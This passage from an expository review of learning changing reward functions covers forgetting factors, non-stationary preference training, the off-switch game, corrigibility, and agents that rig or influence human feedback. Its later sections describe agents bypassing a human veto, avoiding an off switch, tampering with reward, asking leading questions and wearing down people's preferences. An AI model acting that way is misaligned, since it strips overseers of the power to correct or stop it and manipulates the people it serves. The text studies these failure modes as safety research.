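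None of these data concern human preferences, and the method assumes that the parameters before and after a change are independent, which fits preferences badly. If the robot applies the method to the whole list of reward weights and concludes that people have changed their minds about grass, it also discards what it knew about lava. It could track a separate run length for each weight, but that only works if it can separate the evidence about one weight from the evidence about the others.

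### How a robot forgets about lava

The same problem affects a forgetting factor, even when people's preferences haven't changed. After the grass and lava maps, the robot's probability that lava carries a 5-point penalty was 0.785, or log odds of 1.295. Suppose it then works on ten maps without lava. These maps provide no evidence about lava, but λ = 0.8 shrinks the log odds at every update, to 1.295 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.139. The probability falls to 0.53, so the robot has lost nearly everything it learned about lava.

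At 0.785, the robot's average lava penalty is 3.9 points, so it avoids a shortcut that saves three steps but crosses one lava cell. After six maps without lava, the average penalty falls below 3 points and the robot takes the shortcut. Under the switching model, the value falls more slowly, reaching 0.60 after ten maps. Any rule that lets every weight change at the same rate will gradually erase knowledge of rare hazards, because the robot can seldom relearn it.

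Control engineers know this problem well. They often add a forgetting factor, λ, to recursive least squares, a method that updates estimates of a system's parameters as measurements arrive. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) explains that such algorithms can suffer from "estimator windup" unless the data keep providing information about every parameter. Suppose a robot has a Gaussian belief about the lava weight with a standard deviation of 0.5 (a precision of 4). At λ = 0.8, twenty maps without lava reduce the precision to 0.046 and raise the standard deviation to 4.7. The estimate hasn't moved, but a single report with an error variance of 1 would now move it 96% of the way to the reported value, compared with 20% before.

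The condition that prevents this is persistent excitation. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) defines it with the sum

F = φᵀφ added up over a window of consecutive measurements

where φ records which combinations of parameters each measurement depends on. The data are persistently exciting if, for some fixed window length, F always stays above a positive minimum in every direction and below some maximum. In terms of rewards, every combination of weights has to come up regularly. A robot that sees lava once a year doesn't meet this condition for any window shorter than a year.

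### Forgetting only what can be replaced

The remedy in control engineering is directional forgetting, which discards old information only where new data can replace it. When a measurement arrives, the algorithm in *SIFt-RLS* (2024) finds the directions in parameter space that the measurement is informative about. It then splits its accumulated information into a part along those directions and a remainder, and applies λ only to the first part.

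The same idea can be applied to a robot's reward weights, with the precision table Λ as the accumulated information. On maps with grass but no lava, the robot would discount its old evidence about grass and keep its lava belief at 0.785. A direction can also be a combination of weights. In the building where the left ramp was better by a + b, with a the value of reaching the loading bay and b the penalty for using the right ramp, each trip gives information only about the sum. Directional forgetting would discount old evidence about the sum and keep whatever the robot had learned next door about the difference, while discounting a and b separately would weaken the evidence about both the sum and the difference.

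This keeps the robot wary of rare hazards, but it also preserves outdated beliefs about anything the robot rarely meets. If people stopped minding something five years ago and the robot hasn't come across it since, the robot is still as confident that they mind it as when it last had evidence. An engineer might prefer to set the rates by hand, because people are more likely to change their minds about tidy lawns than about lava. With λ = 0.99 for lava, ten maps without it would lower the probability only from 0.785 to 0.76. The engineer would have to judge which preferences are likely to last, because there is too little evidence on rare features to determine the rates.

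### Changing rewards in mice

Much of the work on inferring rewards that change over time comes from neuroscience. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) studied mice in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. Two groups of ten mice could enter and leave the maze freely for seven hours. One group was thirsty and could find water at one end point. The other group wasn't thirsty and had no water in the maze.

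They describe a mouse's reward as a sum of "goal maps", each of which gives a value to every place in the maze:

reward of place s at time t = α₁(t) × map₁(s) + α₂(t) × map₂(s) + …

The maps stay fixed over time, while the weights α follow a random walk. This greatly reduces the number of unknowns, since otherwise every place would need its own value at every moment. The mouse's choices follow a form of the Boltzmann model, in which the mouse plans at each moment as if its present reward would last. The fitting procedure alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights until neither changes.

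Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to 160 of 200 similar trajectories from the thirsty mice and found two maps, one with a high value at the water and the other at the exit. The water was the most rewarding place when a mouse came in, but after about six seconds the exit became more rewarding. The other group also had an exit map, and a second map that rewarded many places inside the maze. The researchers interpret this second map as a drive to explore.

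The model predicted the mice's choices on held-out trajectories much better than two methods that assume a fixed reward. The comparison probably overstates the model's advantage somewhat, because the researchers also used held-out trajectories to choose its settings. They say the method needs over a hundred trajectories, and they analysed them all together afterwards. A robot that has to follow one person's preferences as they change would have far less data. The drift in this study also happens over seconds, within a single visit to the maze, and starts again with the next visit.

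Later studies disagree about what such changes look like. According to *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), animals switch between separate intentions, and a step function describes this better than smooth variation. If people are similar, a switching model will suit them better than a random walk. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that letting the reward change makes an ambiguous problem more ambiguous, because many rewards may now fit the behaviour at every time step. It addresses this with a prior that favours rewards that switch rarely or are built from a small set of shared features.

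### Simulated drift in a language model

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied a forgetting factor to the training of language models. Developers often train these models on comparisons, in which someone has marked one of two responses as better. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the model to fit the comparisons without first learning a separate reward function. It assumes the Boltzmann model with two options, and it treats a comparison from last year like one from today. Son and colleagues multiply each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

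γ^(number of time steps before the latest data)

where γ plays the part of λ. They call the result non-stationary direct preference optimisation.

One test used 10,000 pairs of responses spread over 100 time steps. One automatic judge labeled the early pairs, and a different judge labeled the later ones. The test measured how often Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from 2023, agreed with the later judge on 500 new pairs after training. When the judges disagreed on most of the training pairs and the change came late, the ordinary method learned the old preferences. The discounted method did better by up to 20 percentage points and stayed above 50%, the score for guessing. When preferences didn't change, the two methods performed equally well.

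Discounting helps by giving recent data more weight. If preferences change at step 81 of 100, only the last 20% of the data reflect the new preferences, but with γ = 0.95 those data carry about 65% of the weight.

The results were similar when preferences drifted gradually. Son and colleagues took survey questions on global issues and shifted the answers over time from the typical American response to the typical German, Japanese or Brazilian one. The discounted method scored above 60% on the final preferences, and the ordinary methods scored about 55%. Adding the date to the prompt so that the model could learn how answers change over time made no meaningful difference.

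Son and colleagues also prove a limit on regret under simplifying assumptions, including that the engineer knows in advance an upper limit B on how far the intended weights move in total. Their recommended setting is

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

for d weights and T time steps, so more drift calls for a shorter memory. In their synthetic test, eight weights moved a total distance of about 3.1 over 100 steps, for which the formula gives 0.94. Accuracy in that test stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, so the exact value seems not to matter much. Drift does make data less useful, though. The limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as many. With a fixed reward the usual rate is the square root, and four times as many are enough.

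All the drift in these experiments was artificial. In one set of tests, the researchers also calculated γ from the date of the change, which they knew because they had chosen it. The method treats the most recent preferences as the ones that count, and this gives it an advantage in the tests, which measure agreement with the latest labels. Favoring recent preferences is reasonable if people have reconsidered, but less so if their latest comparisons reflect a passing mood.

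### An agent that revises its own priorities

*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynamic Preference Inference, a method in which an agent infers how to weight its own objectives, such as making progress, saving energy and being fair to others. The agent keeps a probability distribution over how much weight each objective deserves and updates it from the last few states it has been in. No human provides any evidence about the weights, so this is a different problem from tracking changes in people's preferences, though the two sound alike.

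In place of human choices, the agent uses its predicted returns:

P(recent events | weights) ∝ exp(β × weights · predicted return on each objective)

This looks like the Boltzmann model, in which a person's choice supports the rewards under which it was a good choice. Here, though, the agent's situation supports whichever weights make its prospects look best. A further term in the training discourages the agent from giving weight to objectives it can't currently achieve. In the paper's main illustration, an agent in a queue gives morality a weight of 0.8 while it has plenty of time, and 0.3 when time is running out and it decides to push in.

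Cao and colleagues tested the method in simulations where conditions suddenly change, for example when a deadline moves forward or hazards appear. In a maze, their agent reached the goal in 59% of trials, while agents with fixed or hand-scheduled weights hardly ever did. In a queue simulation, it succeeded in 40% of trials, against 25% for the best of those alternatives. But an agent described in an appendix, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning only to succeed, had higher success rates than theirs, 61% in the maze and 47% in the queue, although its average return over all the objectives was much lower. Cao and colleagues nevertheless claim a superior success rate for their method in the paper's text.

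The experiments show that an agent can adjust its priorities to changing conditions without being told about the change, but not that it can follow what people want. For example, if designers want a robot to wait its turn even when it is late, and the robot gives fairness less weight under pressure, it has moved away from the intended reward.

### When the environment and the behaviour change together

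So far the robot stayed in the same park, so a change in the designer's choices pointed to a change in preferences. Robots that learn from a series of environments face a harder problem. Suppose the robot spends the spring in one park, where the staff keep it off the grass on ten maps. It then moves to a second park for the summer, where different staff send it across the grass on ten maps. At least four explanations are possible:

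- **Drift.** People used to mind robots on the grass, and by the summer they no longer did.
- **Context.** People mind in the first park, a formal garden, and don't mind in the second, a playing field. Their preferences have been the same all along.
- **A different person.** The first park's staff mind and the second park's staff don't, wherever they are.
- **A missing feature.** Everyone minds wet grass and nobody minds dry grass, and the robot has no feature for wetness.

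Under a reward with one fixed weight for grass, ten of the twenty choices are mistakes. Under each of the four explanations, all twenty are good choices, so at β = 1 the evidence is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as under a fixed weight. The evidence is equally likely under all four, so more maps of the same kind would never help the robot tell them apart, and its beliefs about them depend on its prior. If drift has a 5% chance before each batch, drift just as the robot moved would be something of a coincidence, but how much this counts against drift depends on the prior probability the robot gives the other explanations.

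In the second park, the choice of explanation makes no difference, because all four tell the robot to cross the grass. It starts to matter when the robot goes back to the first park, or when it rains. The evidence that would separate the explanations therefore comes from changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | First staff, back in the first park on wet grass | First staff, in the second park on dry grass | Second staff, in the second park on wet grass |
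|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Cross | Cross | Cross |
| Context | Avoid | Cross | Cross |
| A different person | Avoid | Avoid | Cross |
| A missing feature | Avoid | Cross | Avoid |

Each row is different, so the three tests together identify the explanation, provided only one of the four applies. Returning to the old environment with the same people and conditions tests for drift, because only drift predicts that they will now choose differently there. At β = 1, each choice on which two explanations differ changes the odds between them by a factor of 2.718, so five choices that all favor the same explanation give odds of 148 to 1.

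Going back isn't always conclusive, because preferences could drift back in the meantime and the first staff may have left. A robot that alternates between the two parks within the same week gets better evidence, because drift should show up in both places at about the same time, while a difference in context will persist. Engineers can also return to an old environment in a simulator. If a designer working in He and Dragan's joint mode revises her reward and this changes the route on an old map, she has probably changed her mind. If only the route on the new map changes, context or a missing feature is a more likely explanation.

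The robot can often detect a different person without any inference by recording who provided each batch. Without that record, the task is harder. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, pooled simulated demonstrations from experts with different rewards and used their method to infer how many kinds of expert there were and who had given each demonstration. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 1.0 with two kinds of expert but only 0.48 to 0.58 with three. One grid had no blue objects, so the expert who liked blue and disliked red could only avoid red, and looked much like the expert who liked black. The result was no better on a second grid with all three colours, because the experts' paths still overlapped too much. As with the ramps, the rewards the robot can tell apart depend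 on the environment.

A missing feature is the hardest of the four to rule out, since it can be anything the robot doesn't measure. For example, one could describe a thirsty mouse in the maze that drinks and then heads for the exit as having a reward that changes, or as having a fixed reward that values water when it is thirsty and the exit when it isn't. Under the second description, the model lacks a feature for thirst. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke et al. (2025) let an animal's reward and choices depend on its recent history as well as its present location, and report that this explains behaviour better than models without history. This suggests that some apparent changes of preference are responses to things a simpler model leaves out. But their model still includes switching rewards, so the result doesn't show which description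 is correct.

The language-model experiments leave the question open too. Son and colleagues switched from American to German survey answers and called this drift, but the answers came from two different groups of people at the same time. Discounting the earlier answers worked because the test covered only the final group. A model that had to serve both countries would have needed information about who was asking.

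If the robot mistakes a difference between places (context) for a change in people's preferences over time (drift), it keeps repeating the same error. Suppose it uses a forgetting factor of 0.8 and alternates between the formal garden and the playing field, with ten maps in each before it moves on. After every move, it plans its first three maps with the wrong belief about grass, and this continues for years because it never learns that the two places differ. If the robot instead mistakes drift for context, it keeps a separate belief for the garden and, when it returns after a year, follows the old wishes of people who have since changed their minds.

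## How should an agent act on beliefs that it will revise and may itself influence?

After seeing only the grass map, the robot in the earlier example crossed a lava cell to save three steps, although it judged that it was equally likely to gain 3 points or lose 2. With a linear reward, maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, so the spread of the posterior did not affect the plan.

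Ignoring the spread of a robot's beliefs about the reward is hard to defend when its designers would gladly give up small gains to avoid a disaster, or when someone nearby could have told it about lava before it acted.

### Planning for the worst case

In Lavaland, the grid where lava appears only after training, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two versions of worst-case planning, both using a sample of candidate weights from the posterior:

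per trajectory: choose the route whose lowest total score, over all the sampled candidates, is highest

per step: give every step its lowest score over the sampled candidates, add these up, and choose the route with the highest sum

Suppose a shortcut crosses one cell of gravel and one of bark, and a detour around both loses 6 points for its extra steps. One candidate reward subtracts 4 points for gravel and nothing for bark, and the other does the reverse. If the robot finds the worst score for each whole trajectory, the shortcut gets −4, so the robot takes it. If the robot instead finds the worst score for each step and adds them up, the shortcut gets −8, so the robot takes the detour. It is then guarding against a reward that penalises both surfaces, which neither candidate does.

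The per-step version nevertheless kept the robot out of lava much more reliably. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because the robot had only a limited sample of candidates. If each of three unfamiliar surfaces is dangerous under 10% of candidates, independently of the others, then all three are dangerous under only one candidate in a thousand. A sample of 500 has a 39% chance of including such a candidate. The per-step version only needs the sample to include, for each surface, some candidate under which that surface is dangerous, and this is practically certain.

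### Worst compared with what?

Worst-case planning can make different choices depending on where the engineers set the zero point of each candidate reward function, a flaw that planning with the average doesn't have. In the town centre, the direct route takes 10 minutes and displaces two people, while the side street takes 12 minutes and displaces nobody. Suppose the robot considers two candidate reward functions, one with weights of −1 per minute and −0.5 per displaced person, and the other with weights of −0.5 per minute and −1 per displaced person.

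| How the robot counts minutes | Direct route under each candidate | Side street under each candidate | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From zero | −11 and −7 | −12 and −6 | Direct route |
| As minutes over 12 | 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | Side street |

Under each candidate, the difference between the routes is the same in both rows. But when the robot measures scores from zero, the first candidate gives every route a low score, so it alone determines the choice. When the robot measures scores from 12, the side street scores zero whatever the weights are, so the direct route wins only if it is better under every candidate.

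The robot therefore needs a deliberately chosen reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three. The first sets the score of the starting position to zero, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The second sets the score of the average features from training to zero, so such a robot tends to do what it would have done in training. The third adjusts each candidate's scores for how much reward is available on the map overall. The training reference worked best, probably because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps for a familiar kind of route to exist. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

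Under worst-case planning, the robot also becomes more cautious as it draws more samples, so a faster computer could change its behavior even if its beliefs stayed the same. If a route's score has a Gaussian distribution under the posterior, the worst of 10 samples is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 1,000 is 3.2 below.

This caution makes a robot miss benefits. Suppose crossing an unfamiliar surface saves 3 points in all but one of a thousand samples, and loses 5 in that one. A robot that plans for the worst case refuses to cross, giving up nearly 3 points on average each time. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) contrasts a car that sees an unknown object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, while a mistake by the vacuum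 cleaner would do much less harm.

### Between the average and the worst

Brown and colleagues let the designer choose a point between these extremes. They measure risk by the conditional value at risk, which is the average score over the worst part of the posterior, such as the worst 5%. A simpler measure, the value at risk, is the score at the boundary of that 5%, so it doesn't reflect how low scores fall within it.

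For example, suppose a shortcut gains 3 points under 97% of the posterior and loses 50 under the other 3%, while the ordinary route scores 0. The shortcut's average is 1.41, so a robot that plans with the average takes it. The value at risk is 3, because the losses lie within the worst 5%. The conditional value at risk reflects those losses, because it averages over the worst 5%: (3 × −50 + 2 × 3) / 5 = −28.8.

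Brown and colleagues then have the agent maximise

m × average score + (1 − m) × conditional value at risk

where the designer picks m between 0 and 1. With these numbers, the robot takes the shortcut only if m is above 0.95. If the possible loss were 5 points instead of 50, it would do so for any m above 0.39. The agent can solve this as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers handle efficiently, and Brown and colleagues report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

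In one of the two case studies, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially for old machines. An agent that planned with the average never replaced any parts. With m at 0, the agent always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values of m gave up a little average performance for a large reduction in the worst losses.

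The reference point also mattered in the other case study, where a single demonstration kept to white cells and left the penalty for red cells unclear. When the agent judged risk by its own total score, its most cautious plan still took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. When it judged risk by how much worse it might do than the demonstrator, it avoided red cells altogether.

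Brown and colleagues' method had better average and worst-case scores than two earlier methods, but both case studies were very small. They also scored every policy against the agent's own posterior, so the comparison shows that the method uses a posterior well, but not that it protects anyone when the posterior is wrong. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to reinforcement learning and reports significant improvements over other methods when limited demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous.

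### Letting a person decide

An agent that is unsure about lava could also propose its plan and wait. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent has a reason to do this. In its model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

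If the person always chooses correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Her veto is therefore worth

value of the veto = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. Suppose the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with a mean of 1. The robot would act without a veto, so the veto is worth the expected harm it prevents. With a standard deviation of 2, the action has a 31% chance of being harmful, and the average harm in those cases is 1.28 points, so the veto is worth 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance falls to 2.3% and the average harm to 0.19, so the veto is worth only 0.004.

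Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who follows the Boltzmann model and is most likely to err when little is at stake. Here is what waiting is worth to the robot, compared with acting at once, if the mean stays at 1:

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Perfect judge | β = 5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.13 |
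| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.01 | −0.23 |

A negative number means that the robot does better, by its own estimate, if it bypasses the person. For a Gaussian belief, the incentive to wait splits into two parts:

incentive = variance × responsiveness − |mean| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

Responsiveness is the average increase in the chance of permission for each extra point of value. In the bottom right cell, the first part is 0.25 × 0.19 = 0.05, and subtracting the second, 1 × 0.28 = 0.28, leaves −0.23. A person who presses the switch at random has no responsiveness, so the robot would treat being switched off by her like a power cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

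Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants may keep it deferential, but it also makes the robot worse at choosing which action to propose. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also concludes that the robot's uncertainty has to be finely balanced for the robot to be both safe and useful.

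### Deference fades as the agent learns

The pattern in the table is a problem for an agent that keeps updating. If engineers report the value of an action with an error variance of 1, four reports reduce the standard deviation of the robot's belief from 2 to just under 0.5. If the mean stays at 1, the veto loses 99% of its value. If the time taken to consult someone subtracts 0.05 points, the robot asks at the start but not after the fourth report. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent has learned all it expects to learn from people, uncertainty gives it no further reason to listen to them.

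The agent might not wait for people to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how a robot's obedience changes over time. In each round, a person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The robot treats every order as evidence about the person's reward weights. Milli and colleagues prove that the best policy is to plan with the posterior mean of those weights, and that this policy earns at least as much expected reward as always obeying. As the robot learns, its obedience falls until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. The less reliable she is, the more the robot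 eventually gains by disobeying her, though it also learns more slowly from her orders.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether deference that comes from uncertainty is desirable or a flaw. The argument in its favor is that a robot with a correct posterior overrules people only when it expects this to serve them better. If the robot is nearly certain that an action helps, and it is right, a human veto would only have blocked a helpful action.

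The argument for calling this a bug is that an agent can be confident and wrong. Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth 1 point, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but its real value is −3. The veto would save 3 points, but the robot values it at 0.004. The robot can't notice the difference because it uses the same mistaken beliefs to calculate the veto's value.

Direct orders may not help either. The robot without a feature for wetness needed eight dry lawns to undo what it had learned from eight wet ones. If it treats an order to cross a dry lawn as one more piece of evidence, and obeys only orders it judges correct, it will keep refusing until it has received eight such orders.

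### A robot with a faulty reward model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents the objection as a small game. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game.) The robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

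The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but the risky action looks better to it either way, so nothing the person says about θ can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, it loses 50 points, which subtracts 2.5 from the expected value of the game. The other cases can't make up for this, since no outcome is worth more than 2.

Adding an off switch helps only if the robot is hard-coded to obey it, rather than free to choose. The person orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. This gives 1 point with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the protection disappears if the faulty robot can find a way around the area where the switch works, because it expects to gain by avoiding that area.

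Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If this reward is large, a robot that works properly also switches itself off, which makes it useless. If the reward equals what the robot expected to get by continuing, the robot is indifferent to the switch, and a trivial gain is enough to make it avoid the switch. Carey concludes that uncertainty about the intended reward can't replace a working off switch, because the switch is meant for cases where every other safeguard, including the prior, has failed.

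### Keeping the agent open to correction

Milli and colleagues accept that the robot's models will be wrong and look for methods that err towards obedience. A robot that lacks a feature people care about obeys too little, while one with irrelevant features obeys more than it needs to, so they recommend including more features when in doubt. They also found an advantage in planning with the maximum-likelihood estimate, the single list of weights that best fits the orders, rather than with the posterior mean. A robot that does this follows its first order as long as some permitted list of weights would make that order the best choice. If it wants to disobey a first order, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it can switch to obeying.

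A related proposal from the same group has the robot obey for a fixed number of steps, then take over only if its model has accurately predicted the person's orders. Carey replies that a system that handles some kinds of error still can't be corrected when it makes other kinds. On all eight wet lawns, for example, "grass is bad" predicted the designer's choices, so the robot would have passed the test before the weather changed.

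A robot that allows for drift in people's preferences never becomes completely certain, so it always has some reason to defer. In the earlier example, where the weight took a small random step between reports, the variance settled at 0.27. If an action's value depended only on that weight and had a mean of 1, letting a perfect judge veto the action would still add about 0.005 to the expected value. Almost any drawback to asking would outweigh that gain.

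Milli and colleagues' guarantee holds if the robot's posterior is correct, and the failures Carey describes occur because it isn't, so the two results are compatible. The two sides disagree about which case engineers should design for. A correct update can produce a wrong belief in many ways, so the argument for an off switch that doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs seems stronger, at least until someone can check those beliefs independently.

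*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a negative result about agents that simply maximise expected reward under their beliefs. In the proposition, the agent can shut down, which yields 0 from then on, or tamper with its reward so that every later step yields more than twice the highest normal reward. This agent is uncertain about the state of the world but not about its reward function, so it resembles the robot of the off-switch game only after that robot's posterior has narrowed to a point.

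### When the agent can steer what it learns

An agent can get an easier goal crudely, by tampering with a number inside a computer, but an agent that learns its reward from people can also influence what they tell it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward while pursuing it, which makes the learning process itself something to optimise.

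In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Becoming a banker earns 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward function. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask. It asks its mother, because her answer leads to the higher reward.

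Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over what might happen. Otherwise the process is unriggable. A stronger property is being uninfluenceable, which means that the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent discovers but doesn't create:

P(reward | history) = sum over environments of P(reward | environment) × P(environment | history)

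The same family can have all three kinds of process. If the parents always agree and the child doesn't know on what, asking either one reveals a fact that is already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable because the child can't change the average answer by choosing whom to ask. The child can still influence the outcome, though, because the choice of parent decides it when the parents disagree.

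Armstrong and colleagues modeled this in a small grid where each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 and the father is closer to the agent than the mother is. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary learner with an agent whose goal is whatever the mother would have said if asked.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | The other agent's reward |
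|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Walks to the mother to hear what it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Avoids asking and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and unknown | Asks the father because he is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent knows what it would be told, but the learning rule leaves the two rewards at even odds until someone tells it, and half of the banker's reward is worth more than all of the doctor's. In the first row, the agent wastes steps on a pointless question, which lowers its score under both rewards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, the rewards can be relabeled so that the best policy is certain to give up reward under every one of them. An agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way.

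### Does Bayesian updating prevent rigging?

Armstrong and colleagues describe uninfluenceable learning as "akin to Bayesian updating", and there is a simple reason to think that a Bayesian agent can't rig its learning. By the laws of probability, its expected posterior equals its prior. Suppose the delivery robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that displaced pedestrians matter, and asks an engineer who gives the right answer with probability 0.731. Its belief will move to 0.731 or 0.269 with equal probability, so its expected value is still 0.5. Choosing the most informative environment makes the belief move further on average but doesn't change its expected value.

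Now suppose the robot can ask a leading question to which the engineer answers "they don't matter" 90% of the time, whatever she really wants. If the observation model includes this fact, the answer carries no information and the belief stays at 0.5. If the model treats the answer as honest, the belief falls to 0.269 nine times out of ten and rises to 0.731 otherwise, for an average of 0.315. The robot can also gain from asking the question, because a reward that ignores pedestrians lets it take the quick route and score higher.

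The disagreement is therefore about whether a real agent would have one model of people or two. An agent that uses the same model to predict the engineer's answers and to interpret them can't expect to gain from a leading question. But if its designers fixed the observation model in advance and the agent learned to predict people separately, it may predict that a leading question will work and still update on the answer as if the question hadn't influenced it. An agent trained by trial and error could also learn to ask leading questions without explicitly predicting their effect, by repeating whatever led to higher scores.

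The defence also requires that the reward be a fact settled before the agent arrived and that nobody alter the learning process. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a learning process humans can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Many of the repairs recommended in earlier sections are modifications of this kind, such as adding a missing feature, correcting β or replacing the prior. An agent that foresees such a repair has a reason to encourage or prevent it, so the repairs that protect people against a wrong posterior also give the agent something to manipulate.

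Armstrong and colleagues' remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is for the agent to pursue the reward that a person would have written down if nobody had turned the agent on, instead of the one they will write down in an hour. The agent can still interfere with the person, but it learns nothing about that counterfactual reward by doing so. The method requires a model of how people would have behaved without the agent, and precise definitions of terms such as "asking" and "parent". It also doesn't correct errors in the source that the designers chose. If the mother is mistaken about her child's interests, an uninfluenceable agent learns her mistake.

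### When the agent changes what people want

Both the Bayesian defence and the counterfactual remedy assume that people's preferences are there to be discovered. An agent can also change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add this possibility to the Markov decision process. In their version, each action affects both the state of the world and the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that determines how she evaluates things:

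P(next state, next cognitive state | state, cognitive state, action)

In a dynamic reward Markov decision process, each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can have several scores.

Suppose people in the town centre mind stepping aside, so the robot loses 1 point for each person it displaces, but they would get used to it and stop minding after 20 trips. Compared with the side street, the direct route saves 2 minutes, worth 1 point in total, and displaces two people. The direct route is therefore 1 point worse on each of the first 20 trips and 1 point better on each later trip, judged by people's preferences at the time. The robot has 100 trips to make and knows all of this with certainty.

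| Whose preferences count | Total for always taking the direct route, compared with the side street |
|---|---|
| People as they are at the start | −100 |
| People as they are during each trip | −20 + 80 = 60 |
| People as they are at the end | 100 |

A robot that maximises either of the last two totals wears people down. Its beliefs about their preferences are correct at every moment, including its belief that they no longer mind. With only 30 trips to make, the middle total would be −20 + 10 = −10, and the robot would leave people alone. This is why some researchers suggest that agents should plan only a short way ahead.

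Carroll and colleagues show that giving an agent a short planning horizon doesn't reliably stop it from influencing people. They prove for a simple class of problems that an agent that maximises people's satisfaction at the time will influence them if it plans far enough ahead and the influence makes their long-run satisfaction higher than it could otherwise be. But a short horizon doesn't prevent influence that raises satisfaction immediately. For example, a recommender system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait because it ignores the loss of users' trust that a system with a longer horizon would take into account.

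### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an agent could have in such a setting:

| Objective | Preferences used to judge each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Gives the agent even more freedom to change her |
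| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, if the agent leaves their course unchanged | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, with no planning ahead | Limits what the agent can do, and clickbait survives |
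| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to decide which |
| Unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | Every set she could come to have | Often permits nothing but inaction |

Using a person's initial preferences can change that person for the worse, even though it seems safe because the agent gains nothing by changing the standard used to judge it. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write, keeps him at it, and leaves him permanently unhappy by his own later standards.

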